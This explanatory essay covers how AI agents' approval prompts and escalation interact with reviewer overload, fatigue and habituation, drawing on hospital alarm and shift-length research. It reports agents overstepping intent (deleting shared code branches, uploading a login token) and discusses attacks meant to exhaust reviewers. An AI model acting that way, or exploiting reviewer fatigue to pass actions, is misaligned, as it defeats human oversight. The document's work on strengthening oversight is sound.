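# How AI agents should adapt escalation when human reviewers are fatigued or overloaded

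## What an agent can do when its reviewer has too much to review

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. For example, an agent can read the receipts from a business trip, work out the amounts and file the expense claim, while a chatbot can only explain how to do so. Ordinary software also takes actions, but a programmer has decided beforehand what it will do in each situation. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Because an agent chooses its steps while it runs, nobody can review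 them in advance and remove the bad ones.

### How an approval prompt works

The model acts on files or bank accounts only through a harness, the software that turns its output into commands and can hold a command until a person has answered. An approval prompt is a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical arrangement, in which Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also decide some answers in advance. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the settings for each kind of action are "always allow", "needs approval" and "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before it sends anyone an invitation.

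An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person instead of deciding alone. The reviewer is the person who approves or refuses, whether a user or a member of staff. An approval prompt can give the reviewer little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. Approval prompts also compete with the agent's ordinary questions for the same person's time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% were to ask about a vague or incomplete request.

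### Why a person decides some actions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Others uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these mistakes to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. A person who knew what the first agent's instruction meant could have refused to let it delete the branches.

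*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that someone must judge an agent's actions while it runs, because tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might invent and a check of the finished output misses some errors. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to be able to monitor a system, interpret its output, intervene and override it. In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for agents, which can take actions such as updating a customer database or making a payment (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, wants human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the human oversight still works. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued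 guidance jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to the news site TechInformed, the guidance calls for approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

Irreversible actions alone would rarely overload a reviewer. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although a model judged each action without seeing what came before or after it. But no rule identifies exactly those actions, and a mistake that can be undone may still be expensive. Companies therefore send reviewers many other actions as well.

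In a hypothetical company, AI agents carry out 1,000 actions a day. About 800 are searches, file reads and edits to drafts. The other 200 are candidates for review because they might delete something, spend money, send data outside the company or change a system that customers use. One person has four hours a day to review them. A proper review takes three minutes, so that person can properly review 80 a day. Ten of the 200 candidates are harmful.

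*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. That figure measures delay, not how carefully people read what they eventually approved.

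### Overload, fatigue and habituation

A reviewer can fail in several ways that look alike from outside and call for different remedies.

A reviewer is overloaded when they receive more requests than they can examine properly in the time available. If all 200 candidates arrive, the reviewer in the example has 72 seconds for each. Even a rested and conscientious person would fail to review them properly at that pace. The remedies are fewer requests, more hours or a second reviewer.

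Fatigue is a drop in performance caused by long work, lost sleep or sustained attention. For example, a reviewer who has been up all night with a broken server might misread one of only five requests the next morning. Cutting the requests to three would do little, but sleep would help, as would having a colleague take over.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal because the signal has been repeated, usually without consequence. For example, a reviewer has seen forty harmless prompts this month to run the same software tests. On the first morning after a holiday, with an empty queue, the reviewer approves the forty-first without reading it, but that one also uploads the results to a public website. The reviewer was rested and had time to read the prompt. Sending fewer harmless prompts or making the upload stand out might have prevented the mistake.

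The usual industry term, "approval fatigue", does not distinguish between these problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the concern of two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, that users habituate to confirmation prompts and start to approve without scrutiny. By the definitions above, that is habituation, so a company that took "fatigue" literally might schedule breaks and see no improvement. Reviewers who are neither busy nor tired can also show automation bias, which MDDI explains as trusting a machine too much because it has worked well so far.

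Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate alone doesn't show which of these failings is responsible, if any, because it could also be high when most requests are harmless.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a harmful action that goes ahead, either because the agent never escalated it or because the reviewer approved it. A false alarm is an escalation of a harmless action.

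| | The agent acts without asking | The agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Miss | Caught if the reviewer refuses; a miss if the reviewer approves |
| **Harmless action** | Work continues and nobody is disturbed | False alarm, even if the reviewer approves at once |

If the company escalates all 200 candidates, 190 of the escalations will be false alarms. Foster describes the choice as weighing the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

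*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) quantifies that balance by scoring a guard, the software that decides which actions to escalate. The guard loses 50 points for letting through an action it should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval and 1 for a false alarm. On a test set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan acknowledges that these values are a choice and that less extreme ones would change the result. The penalties also don't account for the harm a false alarm does if it uses up attention that the reviewer needs for a harmful request later in the day.

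### The choices open to an agent

For any one action, the agent and its harness have six options.

- Do it without asking. Claude Code's automatic mode treats searches and file reads this way, and also edits inside the project folder, which the user can look over and undo later.
- Ask now. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule: escalate if the estimated chance of success is below a set level, or if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. The rule contains no term for the reviewer, so it sends the same requests to someone with an empty queue and to someone with 150 waiting.
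- Ask later, or postpone. The agent works on another part of the task, or looks for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice for agents that share one person's attention. The model also allows an agent to withdraw a question that is still pending.
- Hold the action, so that nothing happens until a person has decided. The guidance from CISA and its partners recommends this for requests to delete logs, TechInformed reports. Logs are what an investigator would need if the deletion turned out to be an attempt to hide something.
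- Pass it to an automated check. Since August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a second model to judge risky actions and block those that look dangerous. For high-stakes changes to live systems Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves.
- Drop it. The agent finds a safer route or leaves that part of the task undone. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, declines some high-risk operations outright, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Before other actions with real-world consequences it asks for confirmation, and on sensitive sites such as email it works only while the user watches.

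Postponing, which delays the question, is easily confused with holding, which delays the action. An agent that postpones its question about a payment but makes the payment in the meantime has in effect chosen to pay without asking.

Designers also use these options in sequence. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent drops it and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If there is nobody to ask, the harness ends the run.

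### Two meanings of "escalate less"

Suppose the company adopts the rule "escalate less when the reviewer is busy" and cuts the requests from 200 to the 80 that its reviewer can examine. The effect of the rule then depends on what the agent does with the other 120.

Suppose agents propose 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer can review only 80. The company might let the other 120 go ahead unreviewed by raising its threshold, the level of estimated risk above which an agent escalates an action. If the risk estimates were worthless, the 120 would contain six of the harmful actions on average. With good estimates, the 120 might contain one or none. Alternatively, the agents might hold or drop the 120. Then no harmful action would go ahead unreviewed, but with worthless estimates, an average of 114 harmless actions would be held or dropped too. The reviewer would see the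 same 80 prompts and have the same approval rate under either policy, so only a record of what happened to the other 120 actions would show which policy the agents followed.

Published designs differ on whether an agent gets more freedom or less when its reviewer is overloaded. The guard in Turan's model can only allow an action or escalate it, so fewer escalations mean more actions without review. Under *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, a flood of escalations narrows what the agent may do or triggers a requirement for a second approver.

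An agent that does less can also cause problems. At 120 held actions a day, the company would have a backlog of 600 after five working days, so holding actions works better for a brief overload than for a permanent shortage of reviewers. Delay can also do damage, for example when the action is to cancel a stolen password. People also get around controls that slow them down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users switch approval off altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A strict rule can lead users to do the same.

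### The main question

The main question is whether adapting escalation to the reviewer strengthens oversight or quietly weakens it. Turan argues for adapting by comparing two guards, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer is tired and ready to click "approve", so a later dangerous request may get less scrutiny than any of the first guard's five. In Turan's simulation, escalating everything let more dangerous actions through than escalating 64% to 72% of all actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. The simulation included no human reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that reliability falls as requests pile up. The argument against adapting is that a rule that relaxes under load gives the least scrutiny when agents are most active, and an attacker or a faulty agent can produce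 load on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind researchers already expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents erodes the skill needed to oversee them. If so, the number of requests a reviewer can handle well will shrink over the years, and a rule that tracks this number will send fewer and fewer actions to a person.

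## What hospital alarms show about people who are asked too often

Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. Researchers have tested that assumption in hospitals, where monitor alarms and prescribing alerts interrupt staff much as approval prompts interrupt reviewers. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and a nurse decides whether to go and look. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor's order appears risky, for example because two drugs interact, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. Overriding lets the order stand, so it corresponds to approving an agent's action.

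The usual names for the problem, "alarm fatigue" and "alert fatigue", are as loosely defined as "approval fatigue". Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field has no agreed definition. But the problem can be deadly. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) cite 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration.

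### How quickly nurses answer

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms correctly reported the patient's state, but most of those needed no response. An approval prompt can also be accurate but unnecessary, such as when an agent asks to delete a file that nobody needs.

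The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to enter or look in, and compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.

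The ward's slowdown came mostly from a minority of very late responses. The median response took 8.3 minutes after nurses had received 80 or more alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of alarms went unanswered for at least 57.6 minutes in the high-alarm group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the low-alarm group. An average or median can therefore hide the cases that matter most for safety.

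The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also need more care, and the nurse may respond slowly because of that extra work. Bonafide and colleagues named workload and severity of illness among the alternative explanations.

The group's larger study, published in 2017, took several such factors into account at once. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, it used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients in one inpatient unit. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and 50 were actionable, or about one for every 11 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes, with large differences between situations:

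| Factor | Faster response (minutes) | Slower response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 | More than two: 10.6 |
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Other conditions: 10.4 |
| Earlier alarms from the patient | Some needed intervention: 5.5 | None needed intervention: 10.7 |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Family in the room | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |
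| Patient on the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 | No: 11.1 |

Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of the shift, which suggests that hours worked are a separate cause. But Healio reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect. This weakens the 2015 result considerably. Workload may have produced the earlier pattern, or the effect may appear only at extreme alarm rates, since the 2015 team had first approached nurses whose patients were in the noisiest quarter of the unit.

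Nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, so they were not ignoring alarms indiscriminately. According to the hospital's summary, they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Bonafide's group suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. The table fits that explanation, since nurses came quickly for a lethal rhythm or for a patient who had already needed help, and slowly when a parent was there to notice trouble. However, the average for actionable alarms comes from at most 50 cases, and it could hide one very late response.

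HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) emphasises the slower responses of nurses with "chronic alarm fatigue". Experienced nurses' longer response times could reflect habituation over years, which a two-hour count of alarms would not detect. They could equally reflect better judgement about which alarms can wait.

### Overload or habituation

For written alerts, the most direct comparison of these explanations is Ancker, Edwards and colleagues' (2017) *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Their software showed the clinicians 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions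 and allergies. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year and accepted 19.4% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

The researchers tested two explanations for these low rates. The first, "cognitive overload", is that clinicians have too much information and too little time or mental effort to pick out what matters. If so, they should accept a smaller share of alerts as their work becomes heavier, more complex or more cluttered with uninformative alerts. The second, "desensitization", is that clinicians become habituated to an alert. If so, acceptance of a new alert should be highest soon after launch and then fall.

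The number of reminders per visit mattered most. Each additional reminder was associated with a 30% relative fall in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder. For example, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four. If the extra reminder caused the fall, the average number accepted per visit would drop from 0.60 to 0.56. The study cannot establish the cause, because it compared averages between clinicians instead of comparing each clinician's own visits with fewer and more reminders. The extra reminders may also have been less relevant.

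About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats.

Total workload had no detectable effect, whether Ancker and colleagues counted patients or visits per year. But annual visits are a poor measure of overload, because a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many days and have just as long to consider each reminder. The study had no data on time pressure, so it doesn't show that people can handle any number of requests. The result suggests that a company should look at how many prompts arrive together, and how many are repeats, before the yearly total.

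The test for fading acceptance covered six new reminders and 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccines in patients over 65. The researchers thought it dropped because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose for about six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

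The result for repeats also fits habituation, which means a weaker response to a repeated signal. Ancker and colleagues counted it as evidence of overload, reasoning that repeats carry little information and add to the effort of finding the useful alerts. A third possibility is that clinicians had already made up their minds, since a good reason to reject a recommendation may still hold when the reminder repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it.

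Other researchers did find a decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors in a Seoul hospital during the first 18 months of a new system. Overrides began to climb after the twelfth month. The average doctor's override rate was 4.9% higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. A decline that begins after a year would be easy to miss in New York, where some of the new reminders may have run for only six months. But the Seoul system also began issuing alerts at a higher rate at about the same time, so the passing of time may not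 have caused the rise in overrides.

The evidence on volume is also mixed. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the percentage overridden, and Bryant and colleagues found none in 2014. But in a randomised trial of public health messages to clinicians by Baseman and colleagues, each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Ancker and colleagues discuss all three.

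Interviews suggest that both mechanisms operate, sometimes in the same person. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The effort of interpreting alerts wore some of them down. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading the rest. Making a mistake could interrupt this habit, but the habit tended to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while. The doctors were recalling their experiences, so the interviews cannot show how often each problem occurs.

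In these studies, the evidence linking irrelevant or repeated alerts to weaker responses is stronger than the evidence for a universal limit on the number of alerts people can handle. If the same is true of approval prompts, how well reviewers handle them depends on the mix of requests as well as the number. A reviewer might properly examine 80 requests that raise varied and plausible risks, but stop reading halfway through 80 requests to run the same tests.

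### Why a high override rate is not proof of error

Studies of drug alerts have reported override rates between 49% and 96%, but many overrides are justified. The software may warn about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years without trouble, or it may lack a fact that the doctor knows. A doctor who overrides 95 of 100 alerts may therefore make fewer mistakes than one who overrides 50, if those 95 were irrelevant.

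Override rates also vary with the situation, which suggests that doctors use judgement at least some of the time. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of the Seoul hospital. Doctors overrode 63.8% of the alerts overall, 57.1% of those for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% of those for the least ill. They overrode 51.9% of allergy alerts and 65.3% of dose alerts. This variation doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right.

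Someone has to examine individual cases to find the errors. In research that Ancker and colleagues describe, experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The only factor they could link to these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. For a company trying to understand its reviewers, this kind of finding is more useful than any override rate because it connects non-critical alerts to wrong decisions.

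A falling override rate can be just as misleading. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose pharmacists accepted seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 they had always overridden. They would still accept the same seven, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%. The change would save them time, but the lower rate alone wouldn't be evidence that they were reading more carefully. Claude Code's approval rate would likewise fall if Anthropic removed harmless prompts, even if users kept approving every dangerous one.

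### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Some programmes have substantially reduced the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, describes a project in the United States in which Clemenson and Tellson adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, "without compromising patient safety". Lewis and Oster reported 31% fewer alarms after they introduced CEASE, a set of nursing practices that includes changing electrodes daily and setting limits to suit each patient. The 31% figure doesn't show whether nurses responded better to the alarms that remained.

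Software that helps nurses choose the limits has had a smaller effect. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, studied such a program in a 56-bed intensive care unit. When nurses had silenced the same alarm five times within 30 minutes, or the patient had been outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time, the monitor offered the nurse the option to change the limit but never changed it automatically. The unit had 4.7% fewer of the alarms that the program covered in the two months after its introduction than in the two months before. Heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3%, but blood-oxygen alarms hardly changed.

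Fewer nurses said afterwards that they had encountered someone ignoring an important alarm. Ruppel and colleagues did not time responses, and their team included staff of Philips, the program's manufacturer. They found no alarm-related adverse events in the unit before or after the change, so the study could not show a reduction in harm and provides only weak evidence that the change was safe.

Shanmugham and colleagues measured how 30 nurses and nursing assistants responded to alarms in a simulator while they looked after mannequins and handled other tasks. Half of them faced 18 alarms at the monitor's default settings. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven alarms that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms addressed 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the default group, and wrongly handled 2.6% of the alarms it addressed, compared with 9.5%.

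The first improvement is partly a result of there being fewer alarms. Participants addressed about 12 of the 18 alarms and between nine and ten of the 11, and both sets contained the same eight alarms that needed action. The drop in mistakes, from roughly 1.2 per participant to about 0.25, is more persuasive. But the researchers knew in advance which alarms were safe to remove, whereas a hospital or company usually has to estimate this.

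Other hospitals tried to improve nurses' response to alarms directly. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under every monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit, while three other units carried on as usual. After 15 days, response times had fallen by 15–23% in the first unit and changed little or not at all in the others. The study did not assign units at random or record patient outcomes. It was also too short to show whether nurses would stop noticing the checklist, as they might stop noticing an alarm.

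Researchers at Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center cut the number of alarms and gave emergencies such as cardiac arrest their own sounds. Nurses responded 15% to 59% faster. Since the hospital made both changes, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

Some attempts to reduce alarm fatigue had disappointing results. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that switched off several heart-rhythm alarms, delayed the blood-oxygen alarm by ten seconds and trained the staff. As the title indicates, these changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual. Ineffective responses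 included silencing an alarm without looking for its cause.

None of the programmes described here was shown to reduce patient harm. A review by Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that benefits varied and that there was limited direct evidence on how well staff watched over patients or whether improvements lasted. The evidence also did not establish that combining several measures works better than using one. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025), a before-and-after study of anaesthesia staff, reports positive results but recommends that later studies include patient outcomes.

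Removing alarms can also cause harm. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, many of which relied on nurses' own reports. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also describes a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on, so nobody noticed the patient's breathing trouble. Judged only by the number of alarms, turning them off would have looked like an improvement.

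### What carries over to approval prompts

The case for removing repeated alarms also applies well to requests from AI agents. A company can count how often its agents ask the same reviewer about the same action, and how often the reviewer refuses. Like the intensive care software, a harness could then offer to change a setting after several identical approvals and leave the decision to a person.

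But the new setting would be harder to define than a monitor's limit. When a nurse raises a heart-rate limit from 120 to 130, the change affects only heart rate, and the alarm still sounds at 131. Permanently allowing "python3 setup.py" also permits any code that someone later adds to the script. A safer rule would have the harness ask again whenever the script changes.

Distinct signals for rare dangers should also help. Nurses responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and an agent's prompt about sending data outside the company could similarly look different from one about running tests. This works only if the harness can recognise the dangerous request, and the special format would lose its effect if designers also used it for dozens of ordinary requests a day.

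The findings on response time apply less well to AI agents. A patient's illness continues while an alarm goes unanswered, so a late response can be fatal. A harness can hold an agent's command until the reviewer answers, and a slow answer then usually only causes a delay. The greater danger is a quick and careless approval. Drug alerts that require an answer before the order goes through are therefore a closer comparison than bedside alarms. The Seoul alerts are a looser comparison because they appeared beside the order and doctors could continue without responding.

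A nurse who ignores the first alarm may also get another chance to respond, because the monitor will usually sound again if the patient keeps deteriorating. When an agent asks to delete a database, a single mistaken approval is enough for it to go ahead.

Nurses and reviewers differ most in what they can see. A nurse can look at the patient, remembers what happened that morning, and may know that this child sets off the oxygen alarm by kicking. That independent knowledge may explain how nurses could ignore thousands of alarms and still reach the important ones in under a minute. A reviewer often sees only the agent's account of what it wants to do. If the agent describes an upload as a routine test run, a reviewer who has seen many routine test runs is more likely to approve it. The nurses' results therefore probably overstate how well reviewers can pick out the few requests that matter,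 unless the harness also shows them evidence the agent did not write, such as the list of files a command would delete or the address an upload would go to.

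## What studies of long shifts show about tired reviewers

Nurses answered alarms slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, but better evidence on fatigue comes from trials that changed doctors' working hours and counted their mistakes.

### Long shifts and serious errors

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Interns worked up to 34 hours at a stretch and 77 to 81 hours a week on the traditional schedule, compared with about 16 hours at a stretch and 60 to 63 hours a week on the new one. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers randomly chose which schedule the intern worked in which unit.

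Doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded possible errors. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern was on, then judged each case. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. The rate of serious errors was 36% higher on the traditional schedule (136.0 per 1,000 patient-days) than on the new one (100.1). A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day. Interns also caused more preventable injuries on the traditional schedule, but that difference could have been due to chance.

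Other staff caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. When a tired reviewer wrongly approves an agent's request, there may be no one else to catch the error before the agent acts.

Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, studied many more interns but relied on self-reports. Across the United States, 2,737 interns filed 17,003 monthly reports. They reported at least one significant error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months without any shift of 24 hours or more, 9.8% of months with one to four such shifts, and 16% of months with five or more. Comparing each intern's own months, the researchers found that the odds of such an error were 3.5 times as high with one to four long shifts as with none, and 7.5 times as high with five or more. The percentages rise less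 steeply than the odds, roughly fourfold between months with no long shifts and months with five or more.

The survey asked interns whether fatigue had caused them to make an error. Szklo-Coxe (2006) objected in *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?* that this wording may have inflated the association, because interns may have blamed fatigue too readily. But if interns had only relabelled their mistakes, they should have reported fewer mistakes with other causes in months with long shifts, and they reported slightly more (odds 1.05 and 1.4 times as high). Relabelling therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although interns may also have remembered more mistakes from exhausting months. The 36% difference in Boston is a better guide to the size of the effect, because observers recorded those errors as they happened.

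### When shorter shifts led to more errors

Shorter shifts led to worse results in a larger trial by some of the same researchers. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, ROSTERS, which ran in six US paediatric intensive care units from 2013 to 2017. It compared two schedules for doctors in their second year of training or later. One included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other rotated doctors through day and night shifts of 16 hours or less.

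In ROSTERS, a cluster-randomised crossover trial, researchers randomly assigned whole units, rather than individual doctors, to one of two schedules and later switched every unit to the other. Each unit had four months to get used to a schedule, followed by eight months of data collection. The researchers could then compare each unit with itself at the same time of year.

Doctors made 1,723 serious errors on the shorter shifts (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days) and 1,268 on the longer ones (79.0 per 1,000 patient-days). The rate was 23% higher on the shorter shifts before adjustment, and 53% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and periods.

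Worse fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because doctors on the shorter shifts slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1 and did better on tests of attention. They slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on the longer shifts. But they also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, because they worked fewer hours and the hospitals had not added enough staff to keep the load constant. In the 2004 trial, by contrast, four interns shared the work on the new schedule instead of three.

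On the shorter shifts, the adjusted error rate was 76% lower in one unit, about the same in two, and 1.5, 2.4 and 5.9 times as high in the other three. The unit that improved started with the fewest patients per doctor, and the three that got worse started with the most. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, one unit had four or five patients per doctor and another already had ten. Charles Czeisler, the trial's senior author, suggests that the extra patients pushed heavily loaded units to a "breaking point".

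To examine this explanation, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how errors would have differed between the schedules if each doctor had had the same number of patients. In one version, shorter shifts reduced errors by 46%. When the researchers sorted workloads into four bands instead of using the exact numbers, the reduction was 26%. With three bands, shorter shifts increased errors by 32%. Czeisler's statement that the new schedule halved errors after adjustment corresponds to the most favourable version.

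The results changed so much partly because workload and schedule changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers also had only one average workload for each unit on each schedule, twelve values in all. They randomised the schedules but not the number of patients per doctor, so units with heavy workloads may also have had weaker supervision or some other problem. Landrigan and colleagues call the workload findings exploratory.

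Still, workload is the most plausible explanation. More frequent handovers between doctors are a less likely cause, because they increased in all six units but only three got worse. The trial shows that shortening shifts can increase errors if the hospital doesn't also control workload.

### Radiologists late in a shift and at night

Reviewing an agent's requests is more like a radiologist's work than an intern's. Radiologists examine one scan after another, and a serious mistake often means passing a scan they should have flagged.

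Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined a year of records from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Later checks found 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations, or about 1.5 per 1,000. More errors occurred late in shifts than early, and they peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. The number of errors in an hour also depends on how many scans radiologists read in that hour, so the peak alone doesn't show how much the risk per scan rose.

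Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference would have appeared even if busy radiologists were no more likely to misread any given scan, because a shift with 120 examinations offers twice as many chances to make a mistake as one with 60. If every examination carried the same small risk, the expected average for shifts with an error would be the mean number of examinations plus the variance divided by the mean. With the study's figures, that is 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, or about 121.

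Studies that calculate errors per examination avoid this problem. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes one by Ruutiainen and colleagues of trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies occurred in 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier reports.

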